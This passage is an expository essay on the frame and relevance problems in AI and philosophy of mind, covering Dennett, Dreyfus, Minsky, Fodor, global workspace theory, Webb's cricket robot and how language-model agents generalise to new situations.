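# Context sensitivity, the relevance problem and how AI agents generalise to novel situations

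## The relevance problem and the agents it concerns

The relevance problem is the problem of how a system responds to what matters in a situation without first examining everything that does not. It grew out of the frame problem, a narrower difficulty in logic that artificial intelligence researchers encountered at the end of the 1960s. Philosophers of mind later took it up because people seem to solve it constantly and nobody could explain how. The problem concerns agents, meaning systems that take in information about their surroundings and act on them. When researchers first encountered the frame problem, engineers wrote by hand the facts and rules that AI systems worked from. Language models learn from data instead, and researchers disagree about whether the problem carries over to them.

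The philosopher Dennett introduced the problem in *Cognitive Wheels* with a story about three robots. R1 learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb about to go off. It finds the room and the key, works out that pulling a wagon through the door will bring out the battery on top of it, and pulls. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has that fact in its memory but does not infer that pulling the wagon will also bring out the bomb. So the designers build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of an action before acting. It has just proved that moving the wagon would not change the colour of the walls, and has started a proof about how many times the wheels would turn, when the bomb explodes. For R2D1, the designers add a method of tagging implications as relevant or irrelevant. R2D1 sits outside the door adding thousands of irrelevant implications, one by one, to a list of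 things to ignore until the bomb goes off.

R2D1 fails because it has to consider an implication in order to dismiss it. Dennett quotes the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who argued that a purely deductive system cannot easily escape this because each new axiom permits further conclusions and none forbids any. Adding axioms about relevance therefore still produces all the unwanted theorems, plus statements that they are irrelevant. Better knowledge would not have saved the robots either. Dennett supposes that R1D1 has perfect probabilities for everything its action might bring about, including 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, 0.999996 that the room will contain no live elephants, and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. Only the last figure matters here, and nothing distinguishes it from the others. Dennett therefore denies that the difficulty is the old philosophical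 problem of induction, which concerns what to believe on given evidence, since an agent could believe all the right things and still fail to find the belief it needs in time.

He wants to explain how people form mostly correct expectations quickly enough to use them. He does not ask for perfection, since people too overlook foreseeable obstacles, as when they get furniture stuck on the stairs.

### The technical frame problem

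The name "frame problem" comes from John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who were trying to describe actions in formal logic. The technical frame problem is how to state what an action changes without listing everything it leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules: a painted object has the colour it was painted, and a moved object is in the place it was moved to. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden, anyone would conclude that there is now a blue object in the garden. In classical logic, the rules imply only that the object is in the garden, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. The obvious fix is to add "frame axioms", which state that moving an object doesn't change its colour and painting it doesn't change its position.

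Two actions and two properties need only two such axioms, but M actions and N properties form M × N pairs, and nearly every pair needs its own axiom because most actions don't affect most properties. With 100 actions and 50 properties, there are 5,000 pairs. If each action changes two properties, 200 of those pairs describe real effects, and each of the other 4,800 needs an axiom that the action leaves the property unchanged. Adding one more property can require another 100 axioms.

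The shortcut is to assume that an action leaves a property alone unless there is reason to think otherwise. Classical logic cannot express this, because it is monotonic: a new premise never removes an old conclusion, so it has no room for a rule with an open-ended set of exceptions. Non-monotonic logics drop that restriction. Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, explains the version that Raymond Reiter proposed in 1980, which in simplified form reads

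R held before the action; it is consistent to assume that R holds after it; therefore R holds after it.

If Alice is in a room and Bob walks in, Reiter's rule implies that Alice is still there, and no one has to write an axiom about her. In 1987 two researchers at Yale showed that a related approach allowed a loaded gun to become unloaded without any cause while people waited. This cast doubt on Reiter's rule too, until work in logic programming resolved it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved".

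Gryz (2013), in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, is less satisfied, and one of his examples raises the relevance problem again. Hermann speaks Pennsylvania Dutch, a kind of German. Pennsylvania Dutch speakers tend to come from Pennsylvania, but German speakers tend not to come from the United States. Default logic lets a system draw either conclusion about Hermann's birthplace and gives no reason to prefer one. A person sees at once that his German is incidental, since he speaks it because he is Pennsylvania Dutch. To do the same, the system would need to identify which information bears on the case, and Gryz observes that this is hard to codify in logic.

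Even where the defaults never conflict, Reiter's rule only determines what a system should conclude about a property it is already considering, not which of the things it knows it should consider. The encyclopedia gives the example of a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard. If a spoon was in the cup, the spoon has moved too. The action and the facts are the same whatever the robot's task, but the task determines which facts matter. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the pot; if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf under the cup is bare. The encyclopedia adds that fast retrieval would not solve this problem, because a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but someone must first realise that the task calls for bananas and mandolins.

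### Acting within a context and moving between contexts

The robot's task, the shelf and the spoon are all part of its context, meaning the parts of an agent's situation that determine what matters for action. An engineer's natural response is to give the robot a description of its context, made up of representations. A representation is an internal state that guides behaviour by standing for something. For example, an entry in R1's memory stood for the fact that the bomb was on the wagon. *Cognition in Context* (Wheeler 2008) calls this the orthodox story in cognitive science and AI, in which intelligent systems build, store and manipulate representations, and deal with context by representing it too. Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known philosophical critic of AI, objected that this leads to a regress, because a system would have to know what is relevant before it could recognise which context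 it was in.

Wheeler divides the relevance problem in two. The intra-context problem is to explain how a mechanism can act flexibly and appropriately within one context. The inter-context problem is to explain how it can do so in a world where adaptation to new contexts is open-ended and nobody can say how many contexts there might be.

Driving offers everyday examples of both problems. When it starts to rain, a competent driver brakes earlier, leaves a larger gap, watches for standing water and ignores the rain on the fields. The driver adjusts continuously, but this is still ordinary driving, and the same things matter as in the dry (grip, visibility, the car in front). Explaining how the driver does this would answer the intra-context problem.

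Suppose the same driver comes round a bend and finds an accident. A police officer may be waving cars through a red light and onto the wrong side of the road, and there may be petrol on the tarmac. If no officer has arrived yet, the driver should perhaps stop and look after someone who is hurt. Rules that held a minute ago no longer apply, and things drivers don't normally look for, such as whether a bystander has a phone, now matter. The driver may never have practised any of this. The inter-context problem is to explain how people cope with such a change without a list of possible changes to work from.

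Wheeler thinks the difficulty becomes serious in cases of this second kind. He thinks AI research continued despite it because most researchers worked in restricted worlds, where a designer could list in advance every context that might arise and every factor that might matter within it. A chess program, for example, never has to decide whether to abandon the game because a spectator has collapsed. Success in a restricted world can show that a system adjusts well within the contexts its designers listed, but it is weak evidence about how the system would do in an open world, because even a system that adjusts perfectly within those contexts could have no way to cope with an unlisted one.

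### How a language-model agent works

Dennett's robots got their facts from their designers, while the agents central to the current dispute acquire almost everything they have through training. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, often many billions of numbers, which training adjusts.

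In pretraining, the developers run the model over an enormous body of text. At each position the model produces probabilities for the next token given the ones before it, and the training procedure compares them with the token that actually follows. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token:

loss = −log p(next token | preceding tokens)

With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.69 if the model gave the actual token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. The procedure then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. No one specifies which of the preceding tokens matter for the prediction. The model's attention component weighs them against one another, and training shapes this weighing along with the rest of the model.

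Pretraining produces a system that continues text but does not yet carry out instructions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of the behaviour they want, usually with the same loss function. They then often train it with rewards. The model attempts a task many times, a scorer grades the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scorer may be a person, a second model that imitates people's ratings, or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. A reward for the final result provides little information about which features of the situation led the model to that result.

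A language-model agent is a model of this sort running in a loop. The software around it, its harness, presents a task and some observations as text. The model's output includes an action, such as a computer command. The harness carries out the command, appends the result to the text, and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model's output marks the task as finished or the harness stops the run. The model can process only the text that fits in its context window. Despite its name, the context window is a limit on text, not a situation in Wheeler's sense. The model's weights normally stay fixed during the task, so anything it learns along the way has to stay in that text or in notes that the harness keeps.

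Such an agent can repeat R1's mistake. Suppose a company asks it to free up space on a server. The agent lists the folders, finds a large one that nobody has opened for a year, and deletes it. The folder held the only backup of the customer records. The listing may have included a file name that indicated this, just as R1 had the fact about the bomb in its memory.

Unlike R2D1, a language model has no axioms written by an engineer and no list of implications to work through before acting. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes values as relevance filters, which direct a creature towards dangers and opportunities and let it ignore neutral background. According to the paper, a neural network also narrows down the possible next steps, by predicting the most plausible continuations of the prompt. This reasonably describes how the model avoids R2D1's paralysis, but it doesn't establish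 whether the model selects well. Plausibility depends on the text the model learned from. The usual next step will often be right when a situation resembles many that people have written about, but stopping at a red light, though usual, may be wrong at the scene of the accident.

*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) recasts the frame problem as a prompt in ordinary language to see how current models deal with it. This kind of test leaves out part of the difficulty, because whoever writes the prompt has already chosen which facts to mention. Dennett borrows from McCarthy a puzzle about missionaries and cannibals who must cross a river in a small boat. A would-be solver suggests walking upstream to a bridge, because the puzzle does not rule one out. Readers find this obtuse because they know that a puzzle contains what its solution needs. A server's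 file system may not contain everything an agent needs to know, so an agent that does well on the written problem might still delete a backup it should have kept.

### New instances and new kinds of situation

Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the cases a system was trained on and those it now meets. If the training inputs x and their correct responses y followed a probability distribution P(x, y), a shift has occurred when the cases in use follow a different one. Sometimes only the frequencies of the inputs change. For example, a driving system trained mostly in dry weather will meet more wet roads in a rainy city, but the right response to a wet road is the same. In other cases the right response to the same input changes, as when a red light no longer means "stop".

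Which of these has happened can depend on the system's input. If the input is only the traffic light, the accident leaves the input familiar but changes the correct answer, and a more capable system would do no better. If the input also includes the police officer, the combination of officer and light is a new input with its own correct answer, and a system that has learned enough about officers might get it right.

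The definition covers both small and very large differences, so a further distinction is necessary. In a new instance of a familiar kind of situation, the same features matter as in training and only their values are new, as when the road is different or the rain is heavier. In a new kind of situation, different features matter, or the old ones require a different response. The boundary is not sharp, since heavier rain can become a flood, but it corresponds roughly to Wheeler's division, and systems can behave very differently on either side of it. Dennett described this difference in programs of his day that relied on stereotypes, which were stored outlines of typical situations such as a visit to a restaurant. The programs coped when events fitted the stereotype or varied in ways the designers had anticipated. When the world turned "perverse", they typically could not recover, and a designer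 had to patch them by hand. He thought this would continue until such systems could learn from their errors without a designer's help.

The scale of current training makes it harder to tell whether a situation is of a familiar or a new kind for an agent. A situation that the designers never foresaw may still appear many times in the training text, in police reports, novels and first-aid manuals. A language-model agent that behaves sensibly at an accident may therefore be dealing with a familiar kind of situation. To claim that the agent adapts to new kinds, a researcher needs some control over what it trained on, for instance by keeping whole environments out of training and testing the agent in them.

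The dispute over whether learned agents escape the relevance problem conflates three questions that can have different answers. The first is whether an agent has to represent its context to respond to it, as the orthodox story assumes and Dreyfus denied. The second is whether learning can replace such representations. It might, or training might instead produce representations of context that no engineer wrote, in which case an argument against representing context would still apply to the trained system. The third is how far a learned sensitivity extends beyond the cases that produced it. Answering this question requires experiments on agents in situations they have not encountered.

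## The regress argument against representing context

The regress argument is the best-known reason for denying that an agent can cope with its context by representing it. An agent that relies on a description of its context must first work out which description fits. To do that it needs a description of some wider context, and so on without end. Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, develops the argument with the example of a program that has to find the eyes in a picture. His target was AI in which engineers wrote the rules that a program used to interpret its data. The steps are roughly these:

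1. The program receives separate elements, such as dots, that have no significance by themselves.
2. An element acquires significance when a rule relates it to other elements. Several rules may fit, so two dots could be eyes, buttons or specks of dirt.
3. Which rule applies depends on the context. To treat the dots as eyes, the program must already have recognised a face.
4. A program can recognise a context only by applying a rule to relevant features. For a face these include its shape and the hair, which the program has to distinguish from shadows and highlights.
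5. Those features are relevant only in a wider context, such as a domestic scene where faces are likely. The program must recognise the scene as social, and not as a piece of weather, if it is to select the people and not the clouds.
6. Recognising the wider context takes a further selection of relevant features, which takes a context wider still. The program has nowhere to begin.

Dreyfus grants that the regress could have stopped. A stickleback always responds in the same way to a red marking on another stickleback, and needs no wider context to interpret the marking. If the human world contained patterns like that, a program could use them to switch to the right context. He thinks it doesn't, because no word or object seems always to be relevant and to have the same significance. He presents this as an empirical claim on which the evidence is against the programmers, but says that nobody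 has proved this sort of AI impossible.

Programmers could instead write a hierarchy of contexts themselves, using their own sense of what matters to people. Dreyfus answers that any fact may become important in some situation, so the programmers would have to spell out everything a person takes for granted.

People avoid the regress, on his account, because they are never outside a context. They carry over the situation they were in a moment ago and update it when something happens that matters in that situation. Someone leafing through a family album does not have to establish that the pictures show people. A program that keeps a record of its last context still needs something to determine which new events call for a different one. The driver who comes round a bend and finds an accident was until then in the context of ordinary driving, where a bystander's phone is irrelevant.

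### Stored descriptions of typical situations

Minsky (1974), an AI researcher, proposed a way to supply contexts ready-made. *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* suggested that a person who meets a new situation selects a "frame" from memory, a data structure that represents a stereotyped situation, such as being in a living room or going to a child's birthday party. (The word has a different meaning in "frame problem".) The top levels of a frame contain what is always true of the situation. Below them are slots, most of which hold default values until the system finds something that fits better. For an American birthday party, the defaults include guests in their Sunday best, games such as hide and seek, a cake with candles, and a present that must please the host.

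Minsky applies the idea to a children's story. Jane is invited to Jack's party. She wonders if he would like a kite, then goes to her room and shakes her piggy bank, which makes no sound. Most young readers understand that Jane wants to buy Jack a kite and has no money, although the lines about the kite and the bank mention neither a present nor money. According to Minsky, they understand this because the party frame has an empty slot for the present, with questions attached about whether Jack will like it and where the money will come from. The reader puts the kite in the slot and uses the silent piggy bank to answer the question about money. The frame already links the few relevant facts, so the reader can find them without surveying the rest.

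In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) recalls that Minsky was convinced a few million facts would give a computer common sense. Dreyfus thought the difficulty was knowing which facts were relevant at a given moment. Frames did not satisfy him because, although they sort facts by situation, a system of frames is not itself in a situation. To find the right frame, it would need another frame for recognising the situation, then another for recognising when to use that one, and so on.

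Minsky anticipated the question of how one locates a frame for a new situation, and admitted that a complete theory would need some global scheme for organising knowledge. In his partial answer, incomplete evidence or an expectation, rather than another frame, brings up a frame, and the system then tests whether it fits. If the system cannot fill the slots acceptably, the particular failure helps it choose a replacement from a network of similar frames. For example, a program that has mistaken a box for a cube might try the frame for a box lying on its side.

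This is a better reply than Dreyfus allows, since a system that guesses and corrects itself need not recognise its context beforehand. But the test can only detect a mismatch in a slot that the frame has. If there is no cake, the party frame fails visibly. If a guest is allergic to nuts and the frame has no slot for allergies, the program can fill every slot correctly and still serve a cake with nuts in it. Minsky wondered whether the world is regular enough for sets of questions compiled in advance to work smoothly, and thought the answer was mixed.

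*A Birthday Party Frame System* describes a party-planning program that Clemenson, a researcher at MIT, wrote to find out how useful the laboratory's frames software was. But the program never has to work out that its context is a birthday party, because whoever runs it already wants to plan one.

### Holism, skill and context-free elements

Wheeler separates three objections of unequal strength in Dreyfus's work. One comes from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who held that things have their everyday meaning only as parts of a network of uses and purposes. Wheeler gives the example of his computer, which he uses in his office to write a paper, for the sake of being an academic. The computer is also used for games, which connects it to negotiations with his son about playing time, and through those to being a good parent and to football training on Saturdays. Significance is therefore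 holistic, in that what one thing means depends on its connections to many others. Copying the whole network into a program looks like a hopelessly large task, and it may have no end.

The argument from holism is an objection to representing a context completely, which no agent needs to do. Minsky's frames, for example, store only a small piece of the network. Holism does show that nobody can be sure in advance that the omitted pieces will never matter. This makes it harder to choose which pieces to store, but it doesn't by itself produce a regress.

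The objection from skill depends on a distinction between know-how, or skill in doing something, and know-that, or knowledge of facts that one can state. In Wheeler's reconstruction, the representations that AI uses are a form of know-that, while sensitivity to context is a skill and so a form of know-how. Since know-how does not reduce to know-that, such representations cannot explain sensitivity to context.

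Dreyfus admits that for years he suspected, without having an argument for it, that facts and rules could not capture a skill. His brother Stuart supplied an argument based on how people learn. A beginner at chess applies rules to features that anyone can pick out, such as the balance of material. With experience, the player learns to see features that depend on the whole position, such as a weakness on the king's side, and a grandmaster sees almost immediately what to do. Dreyfus sees no reason to suppose that the grandmaster is still following rules, whether the beginner's or any others. The AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum had argued that people who once learned a rule for tying their shoelaces must still follow it unconsciously. Dreyfus compares this to claiming that a cyclist who learned with training wheels must now have invisible ones.

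Dreyfus's critics replied that describing how expertise feels does not reveal what causes it. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, thought the main evidence for their explanation was the lack of any rival. The Dreyfus brothers then suggested that the brain might match whole situations, as holograms do, without breaking them into features. Dreyfus later conceded that this was unconvincing because no one had found anything like a hologram in the brain. Neural networks, which learn responses from examples, gave him a more plausible alternative.

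The premises about knowledge can also be disputed. In 2001 the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that know-how is a kind of know-that: someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way to ride one. Even if they are wrong, an internal state, such as a robot's record of how far its arm has turned, can stand for something and guide behaviour without being a fact that anyone could state. So the objection from skill counts against systems that consist of stated facts and rules, but not against every system that uses representations.

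Wheeler gives most weight to the third objection, the regress itself. Heidegger observed that people hear a motorcycle or a creaking wagon, and need an artificial frame of mind to hear a pure noise. Mainstream cognitive science instead starts from raw sensory input. In David Marr's theory of vision, for example, the input is an array of light intensities and the output is a model of three-dimensional shapes. Neither includes what the shapes matter for, so a later process has to add that.

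Wheeler describes what follows in levels. At level 0 are context-free elements, such as the two dots. At level 1 is something that assigns relevance to them, perhaps a rule that dots in a certain position on a face are eyes. But that rule is just another stored item, and a further item at level 2 has to determine when it applies. In general,

using an element at level n requires an element at level n + 1, for every n.

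If that is true, no finite stock of rules is enough to use even one element.

Wheeler also cites Terence Horgan and John Tienson's point about memory. If a system retrieves an item before judging whether it is relevant, it will also have to retrieve irrelevant items in order to reject them, which is why one of Dennett's robots failed. If it judges relevance first, it has to judge an item that it has not yet looked at.

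Tagging stored information might avoid the regress, much as a library's subject headings let readers reject most books without fetching them. A librarian writes those headings in advance, so a heading can help with a later question only if that question resembles one the librarian had in mind. Tags therefore solve the retrieval problem in familiar contexts but help much less in new ones.

### When any belief may matter

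The philosopher Jerry Fodor disagreed with Dreyfus about representation but arrived at a similar difficulty. He thought that computing over representations was the only plausible account of the mind anyone had, and that it could not explain how people find what is relevant. Chow (2013), in *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?*, illustrates the reason with a football match. If a friend drinks heavily whenever their team wins, the result of the team's match tonight is good evidence about whether there is beer in the friend's fridge, although the two facts seem unrelated. Given suitable background beliefs, any belief may bear on any other. Fodor called a system with this property isotropic.

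Perception mostly doesn't draw on everything a person believes. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. The visual system doesn't use the measurement because it works from its own small store of information, so it has little to search. Reasoning has no such limit, and Fodor thought a person has far too many beliefs to search them all whenever they see clouds and have to decide whether to take an umbrella. A thinker that cannot search everything needs a rule for when to stop, but the next belief might have been the important one. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem".

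Shanahan and Baars (2005) object in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem* that a large store need not take long to search. The number of steps needed to find an item in a suitably ordered index of n items grows only as log₂ n, so searching a billion items takes about 30 steps.

As with the search for bananas and mandolins, this helps only once the system knows what to look up. In the football example, a search for "beer" and "fridge" will not find the match, because the link depends on combining beliefs about the team and the friend's habits. Someone with a million beliefs could combine them into about 500 billion pairs and about 170 million billion groups of three. Shanahan and Baars acknowledge that a relevant conclusion may follow from beliefs without being obvious from them. They set the matter aside because they think that how far a thinker can work out the consequences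 of its beliefs is a different question from how it selects relevant information. The two are hard to separate in the football example, since the result becomes relevant only through what several beliefs jointly imply. A theory has to explain how people would still think of the match fairly easily.

Fodor had another argument, based on what computation is. A computer operates on a symbol according to its form, which is the same wherever the symbol occurs, but the relevance of a belief changes with the context. This argument looks less serious, because a program can take the context as a further input. The real disagreement is over how much context the program would need. Fodor thought it might need the entire belief system, and Chow doubts that anyone else believes this.

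### Rules of thumb and limited resources

Most replies to Fodor accept that a system may miss something relevant so that its search can end. A heuristic, or rule of thumb, lets the search end by limiting what the system examines. For example, some psychologists and computer scientists proposed in 1986 that a system should apply the strongest rules and those that best suit its goal. Wheeler asks how the system would identify the rules that best suit its goal. If it needs a second heuristic to choose the first, it needs a third to choose the second, and so on. Fodor made much the same objection.

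Chow thinks the regress argument fails. A few features of the problem may trigger a heuristic directly, at the risk of an occasional mistake. Or the heuristic may be built into the system, in which case the system never chooses it.

Chow doesn't accept heuristics as a full solution. They can limit what a thinker considers, but he distinguishes this from ensuring that most of what it considers is relevant. He argues that when programs that use heuristics also consider the right things, it is because programmers had already worked out what was relevant to the task. He is also sceptical about the simple heuristics that the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has studied. One of them tells a person who has heard of only one of two cities to guess that it is the larger. Rules like this work best for choices between two options that the person knows little about, but everyday decisions often involve many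 options and familiar things. Chow attributes much of people's success to the highly organised structure of human cognition. That seems reasonable, but we would then need to explain where that organisation comes from.

In Herbert Simon's theory of bounded rationality, people have limited time, memory and attention, so they "satisfice", meaning that they stop looking once they find an answer that is good enough. Wheeler poses a dilemma for using such shortcuts to solve the relevance problem. If a thinker has to judge when a shortcut is appropriate, that judgement also depends on context, and the problem returns. If the shortcut applies everywhere, there is no reason to expect it to keep what is relevant and exclude what is not. For example, a timer could force one of Dennett's robots to act after working out a hundred implications, but all hundred might be irrelevant ones about the walls and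 the wheels. Chow adds that a satisficing thinker needs a standard of "good enough" and a way to tell when it has met that standard.

The second half of Wheeler's dilemma needs more argument. Evolution or training could fit a fixed shortcut to the surroundings in which the thinker uses it. The shortcut might then select relevant things quite reliably in those surroundings, but it might not do so elsewhere. In Wheeler's terms, such a shortcut could help with the intra-context problem but leave the inter-context problem unsolved.

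Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's relevance theory, developed in the 1980s to explain how people understand each other, offers a standard of "good enough". Information is more relevant to someone the more useful conclusions it leads to and the less effort it takes to process. Listeners try out interpretations in the order they come to mind and stop at the first that makes the remark worth hearing. Suppose the fuel gauge is low and a passenger says there is a garage in two miles. The driver concludes that they can buy petrol there and stops interpreting the remark, without considering what the garage is built of. Fodor thought nobody could supply this kind of stopping rule. Chow lists Sperber and Wilson among the theorists who hold that a search can be manageable without ruling out most of a person's beliefs beforehand.

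However, the rule succeeds only if good interpretations come to mind early, and an ordering that puts them early already reflects what is relevant. In conversation, the speaker does much of the work of selecting what is relevant. The driver can assume that the passenger mentioned the garage because the driver needed it. At the scene of an accident, no speaker has pointed out the petrol on the tarmac. Sperber and Wilson extend the theory beyond conversation by claiming that human perception and memory tend to pick out whatever is likely to be relevant. That may well be true, but it only describes the ability that philosophers wanted to explain.

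### Parallel processes and the global workspace

Shanahan and Baars think Fodor and Dennett went wrong by imagining a single process that goes through the candidates one at a time. They propose an arrangement that Baars had put forward in the 1980s as a theory of consciousness, in which many specialised processes run at the same time and compete for access to a "global workspace". Whatever enters the workspace goes out to all the other processes, which may produce something new in response.

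Their example is someone who looks at an inkblot and sees an elephant. A serial system would check whether the blot was a face, then a butterfly, and so on until it reached elephants. In the workspace model, one process is permanently tuned to elephant-like shapes. A blot of the right shape activates it strongly, and its result enters the workspace. One way to build this is to have each process score its own relevance, with the highest-scoring process's result entering the workspace. The system does not need to list the irrelevant possibilities, and no central process needs to know in advance where useful information will come from.

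Shanahan and Baars find support in computer models of analogy, where the useful memory may come from an unrelated subject. A model called MAC/FAC first compares the present problem with every stored case, using a crude measure that takes little computation, and then examines a few of the best matches in detail. This directly answers Horgan and Tienson, because the first comparison estimates an item's relevance before the system examines it properly. Shanahan and Baars concede that another model, ARCS, offers only modest support. In the worst case, part of its running time grows with the square of the number of stored cases, so ten times as many cases could make that part take a hundred times as long.

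They also cite a brain imaging experiment in which words shown too briefly to notice activated only the visual areas for words, while the same words, when consciously seen, also activated parietal and prefrontal areas. This fits the idea that conscious information spreads widely, but has no bearing on whether the brain selects the right information to spread.

That depends on the scores, and the elephant process measures resemblance, which is not the same as relevance. The two coincide when a psychologist asks what the blot looks like. If somebody spills the same ink over a contract, the blot looks just as much like an elephant, but what matters now is which words it covers, so the score should fall. It could fall, because each process receives the contents of the workspace and might adjust its score to them, but the architecture alone does not ensure that the adjustment is a good one. The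 workspace shows how a system could bring together information from anywhere without an endless search, but something else has to make the scores follow the context.

### The premises behind the regress

The regress argument depends on two premises. The first is that a system starts from context-free elements, which have no significance for action until something gives them some. The second is that the system gives them significance by applying further explicit rules, which are also context-free elements. If either premise is false, the system does not need an endless series of levels.

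A smoke alarm shows that the regress doesn't start without the assumption of context-free elements. Smoke sets off the siren without the alarm first having to establish that it is in a house, or that fires matter there, because its designer built it for a place where smoke usually means fire. No rule has to give the smoke its significance. But the alarm also goes off when someone burns toast, which illustrates Dreyfus's remark about sticklebacks that a fixed response works only where the signal has a fixed significance. Wheeler thinks that mechanisms fitted to their contexts can achieve far more than this, and he supports this view with situated robots, which sense their surroundings continually as they act.

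Now keep the context-free elements, and suppose that the system weighs them together by a fixed procedure. Say that there is a 1% chance of a face in a given part of a picture, or odds of 1 to 99. A pair of dots is 5 times as likely to appear there if there is a face as if there isn't, an oval outline 6 times, and a patch of hair-like texture 10 times. If the three features are otherwise independent, the odds of a face when all three appear are

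(5 × 6 × 10) to 99 = 300 to 99,

which is a probability of about 75%. The program did not have to recognise the face before it could use the dots, and it did not have to recognise the dots as eyes before it could find the face. Nor did it consult a rule about when to multiply. Every computer carries out its basic instructions in this way, since the hardware executes them without looking up further instructions on how to do so.

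Dreyfus could object that whoever chose these three features and their weights was thinking of portraits, and that the same procedure might find faces in a photograph of clouds. That is a fair criticism of how well the procedure selects, but it doesn't show that the procedure cannot start. Once it has run, the program can store the result, that there is probably a face here, and use it to interpret the rest of the picture. That stored result is a representation of context. The regress argument therefore rules out systems in which explicit rules settle relevance at every level, but not systems that represent their context after some other mechanism has selected what to represent.

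Dreyfus himself left one such possibility open. He wrote that children must begin with some fixed responses, or they could never start to learn, and that they outgrow these responses as they mature. He asked whether a computer could begin in the same way and develop intelligence, and said that the psychology and computing of the time could not answer the question. He was not hopeful, because Jean Piaget's studies of children suggested to him that learning requires the same abilities as mature intelligence.

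## Building context into the mechanism

The regress argument gives cognitive scientists little reason to abandon representations of context unless they have an alternative. Wheeler takes this point from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who held that scientists give up a framework only when a promising rival is available. The smoke alarm hints at a rival, since it responds to smoke without first working out where it is. Wheeler calls this kind of link between sensing and acting a special-purpose adaptive coupling. It works only in the situation it fits, so it needs no description of that situation. His examples are robots that do more than an alarm.

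### A robot that finds a singing cricket

Male crickets sing to attract females, and a female can find a singing male in complete darkness. She has to distinguish his song from other sounds and work out where it is coming from. Barbara Webb, who uses robots to test theories about animals, tested whether one simple mechanism could do both, rather than one step to recognise the song and another to locate it. *Phonotaxis in Crickets and Robots*, by Webb and Harrison, describes one such robot, which has wheels, two microphones and four simulated neurons.

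The robot finds the direction of the sound with a circuit that imitates a cricket's ears. A cricket's eardrums are on its front legs, and an air-filled tube joins them, so each eardrum receives the sound both directly and through the tube from the other side. The robot's microphones are 18 mm apart. The circuit takes the signal at each microphone and subtracts the signal at the other, delayed by 53 microseconds. This delay is a quarter of a cycle of the male's song, which has a frequency of about 4.7 kHz.

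Webb and Reeve, in *Robot Models of Cricket Auditory Behaviour*, explain how the circuit responds to sound from one side, say the left. The sound reaches the right microphone a quarter of a cycle after the left one, and the circuit delays the right signal by another quarter before subtracting it from the left signal. The two are then half a cycle apart, so subtracting them gives a strong result. On the right, the direct sound and the delayed left signal are both a quarter of a cycle late, so they cancel. The output is therefore stronger on the side the sound is coming from. At other frequencies the delays no longer match the wave, and the robot locates the sound less well.

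Timing takes care of recognition. The song consists of short bursts of sound, and female crickets prefer bursts about 42 milliseconds apart. The robot responds to them as follows:

1. Each ear drives an auditory neuron, which fires sooner if the signal is stronger.
2. Each auditory neuron excites the motor neuron on its own side and weakens the corresponding connection on the other side, so whichever fires first controls the response.
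3. The connection to the motor neuron tires under rapid firing and needs a gap to recover, so only the start of each burst has much effect.
4. The motor neuron fires if several starts come close enough together for their effects to add up. The robot then turns to that side.

A continuous tone has only one start, so it produces no turn. If the bursts come too fast, the connection has no time to recover, and if they come too slowly, the effect of one fades before the next arrives. No part of the robot compares the sound with a stored song.

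Webb and Harrison tried nine intervals between bursts, from 18 to 82 milliseconds. The robot tracked the sound at intervals from 26 to 58 milliseconds, and did best between 34 and 50, much as crickets do. When two speakers played the same song, the robot headed for one of them, usually the louder, although nobody had designed it to choose. Webb and Harrison also played the song from directly overhead, with a continuous tone on one side. The robot turned away from the tone, because the song's rhythm was clearer on the other side. Crickets do the same, which biologists had taken as a sign that crickets have a separate circuit for recognising the song.

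Wheeler, who worked from Webb's earlier papers, attributes the selectivity to the two auditory neurons, whose activity dies away at a rate that matches the song. His argument doesn't depend on which part produces the selectivity. A general-purpose hearing system would identify all kinds of sound and then need something else to pick out the relevant ones. In this robot, sounds unrelated to finding a mate don't affect the motors. The context is implicit in the spacing of the microphones and the timing of the neurons, so the robot doesn't have to work it out.

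The four-neuron model has done less well as a theory of real crickets. Webb and Scutt (2000), in *A simple latency-dependent spiking-neuron model of cricket phonotaxis*, found that the robot behaved much like a cricket except when tested with a "split" song. The model also predicts that when sound comes from both sides, a cricket will turn towards the side where the bursts start slightly earlier. Webb and Reeve report that crickets did not do this, and their revised model filters the sound for the right rhythm before any turn. A 2015 study described in Neuroscience News' *Neural Circuit in the Cricket Brain Detects the Rhythm of the Right Mating Call* found five neurons in the female's brain that together detect the song's pulse pattern. So real crickets probably have a separate recognition circuit. Such a circuit is still tuned to one song and needs no description of the cricket's situation,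 which is all that Wheeler's argument requires.

Critics might also object that an insect's reflex reveals little about people, whose contexts are largely cultural and who learn most of their routines. Wheeler replies that learning can install a special-purpose coupling just as evolution can. An experienced driver's habit of braking earlier in the rain could be an example. Much human skill could therefore work this way, but Wheeler's reply doesn't establish how much does.

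### A map of places to avoid

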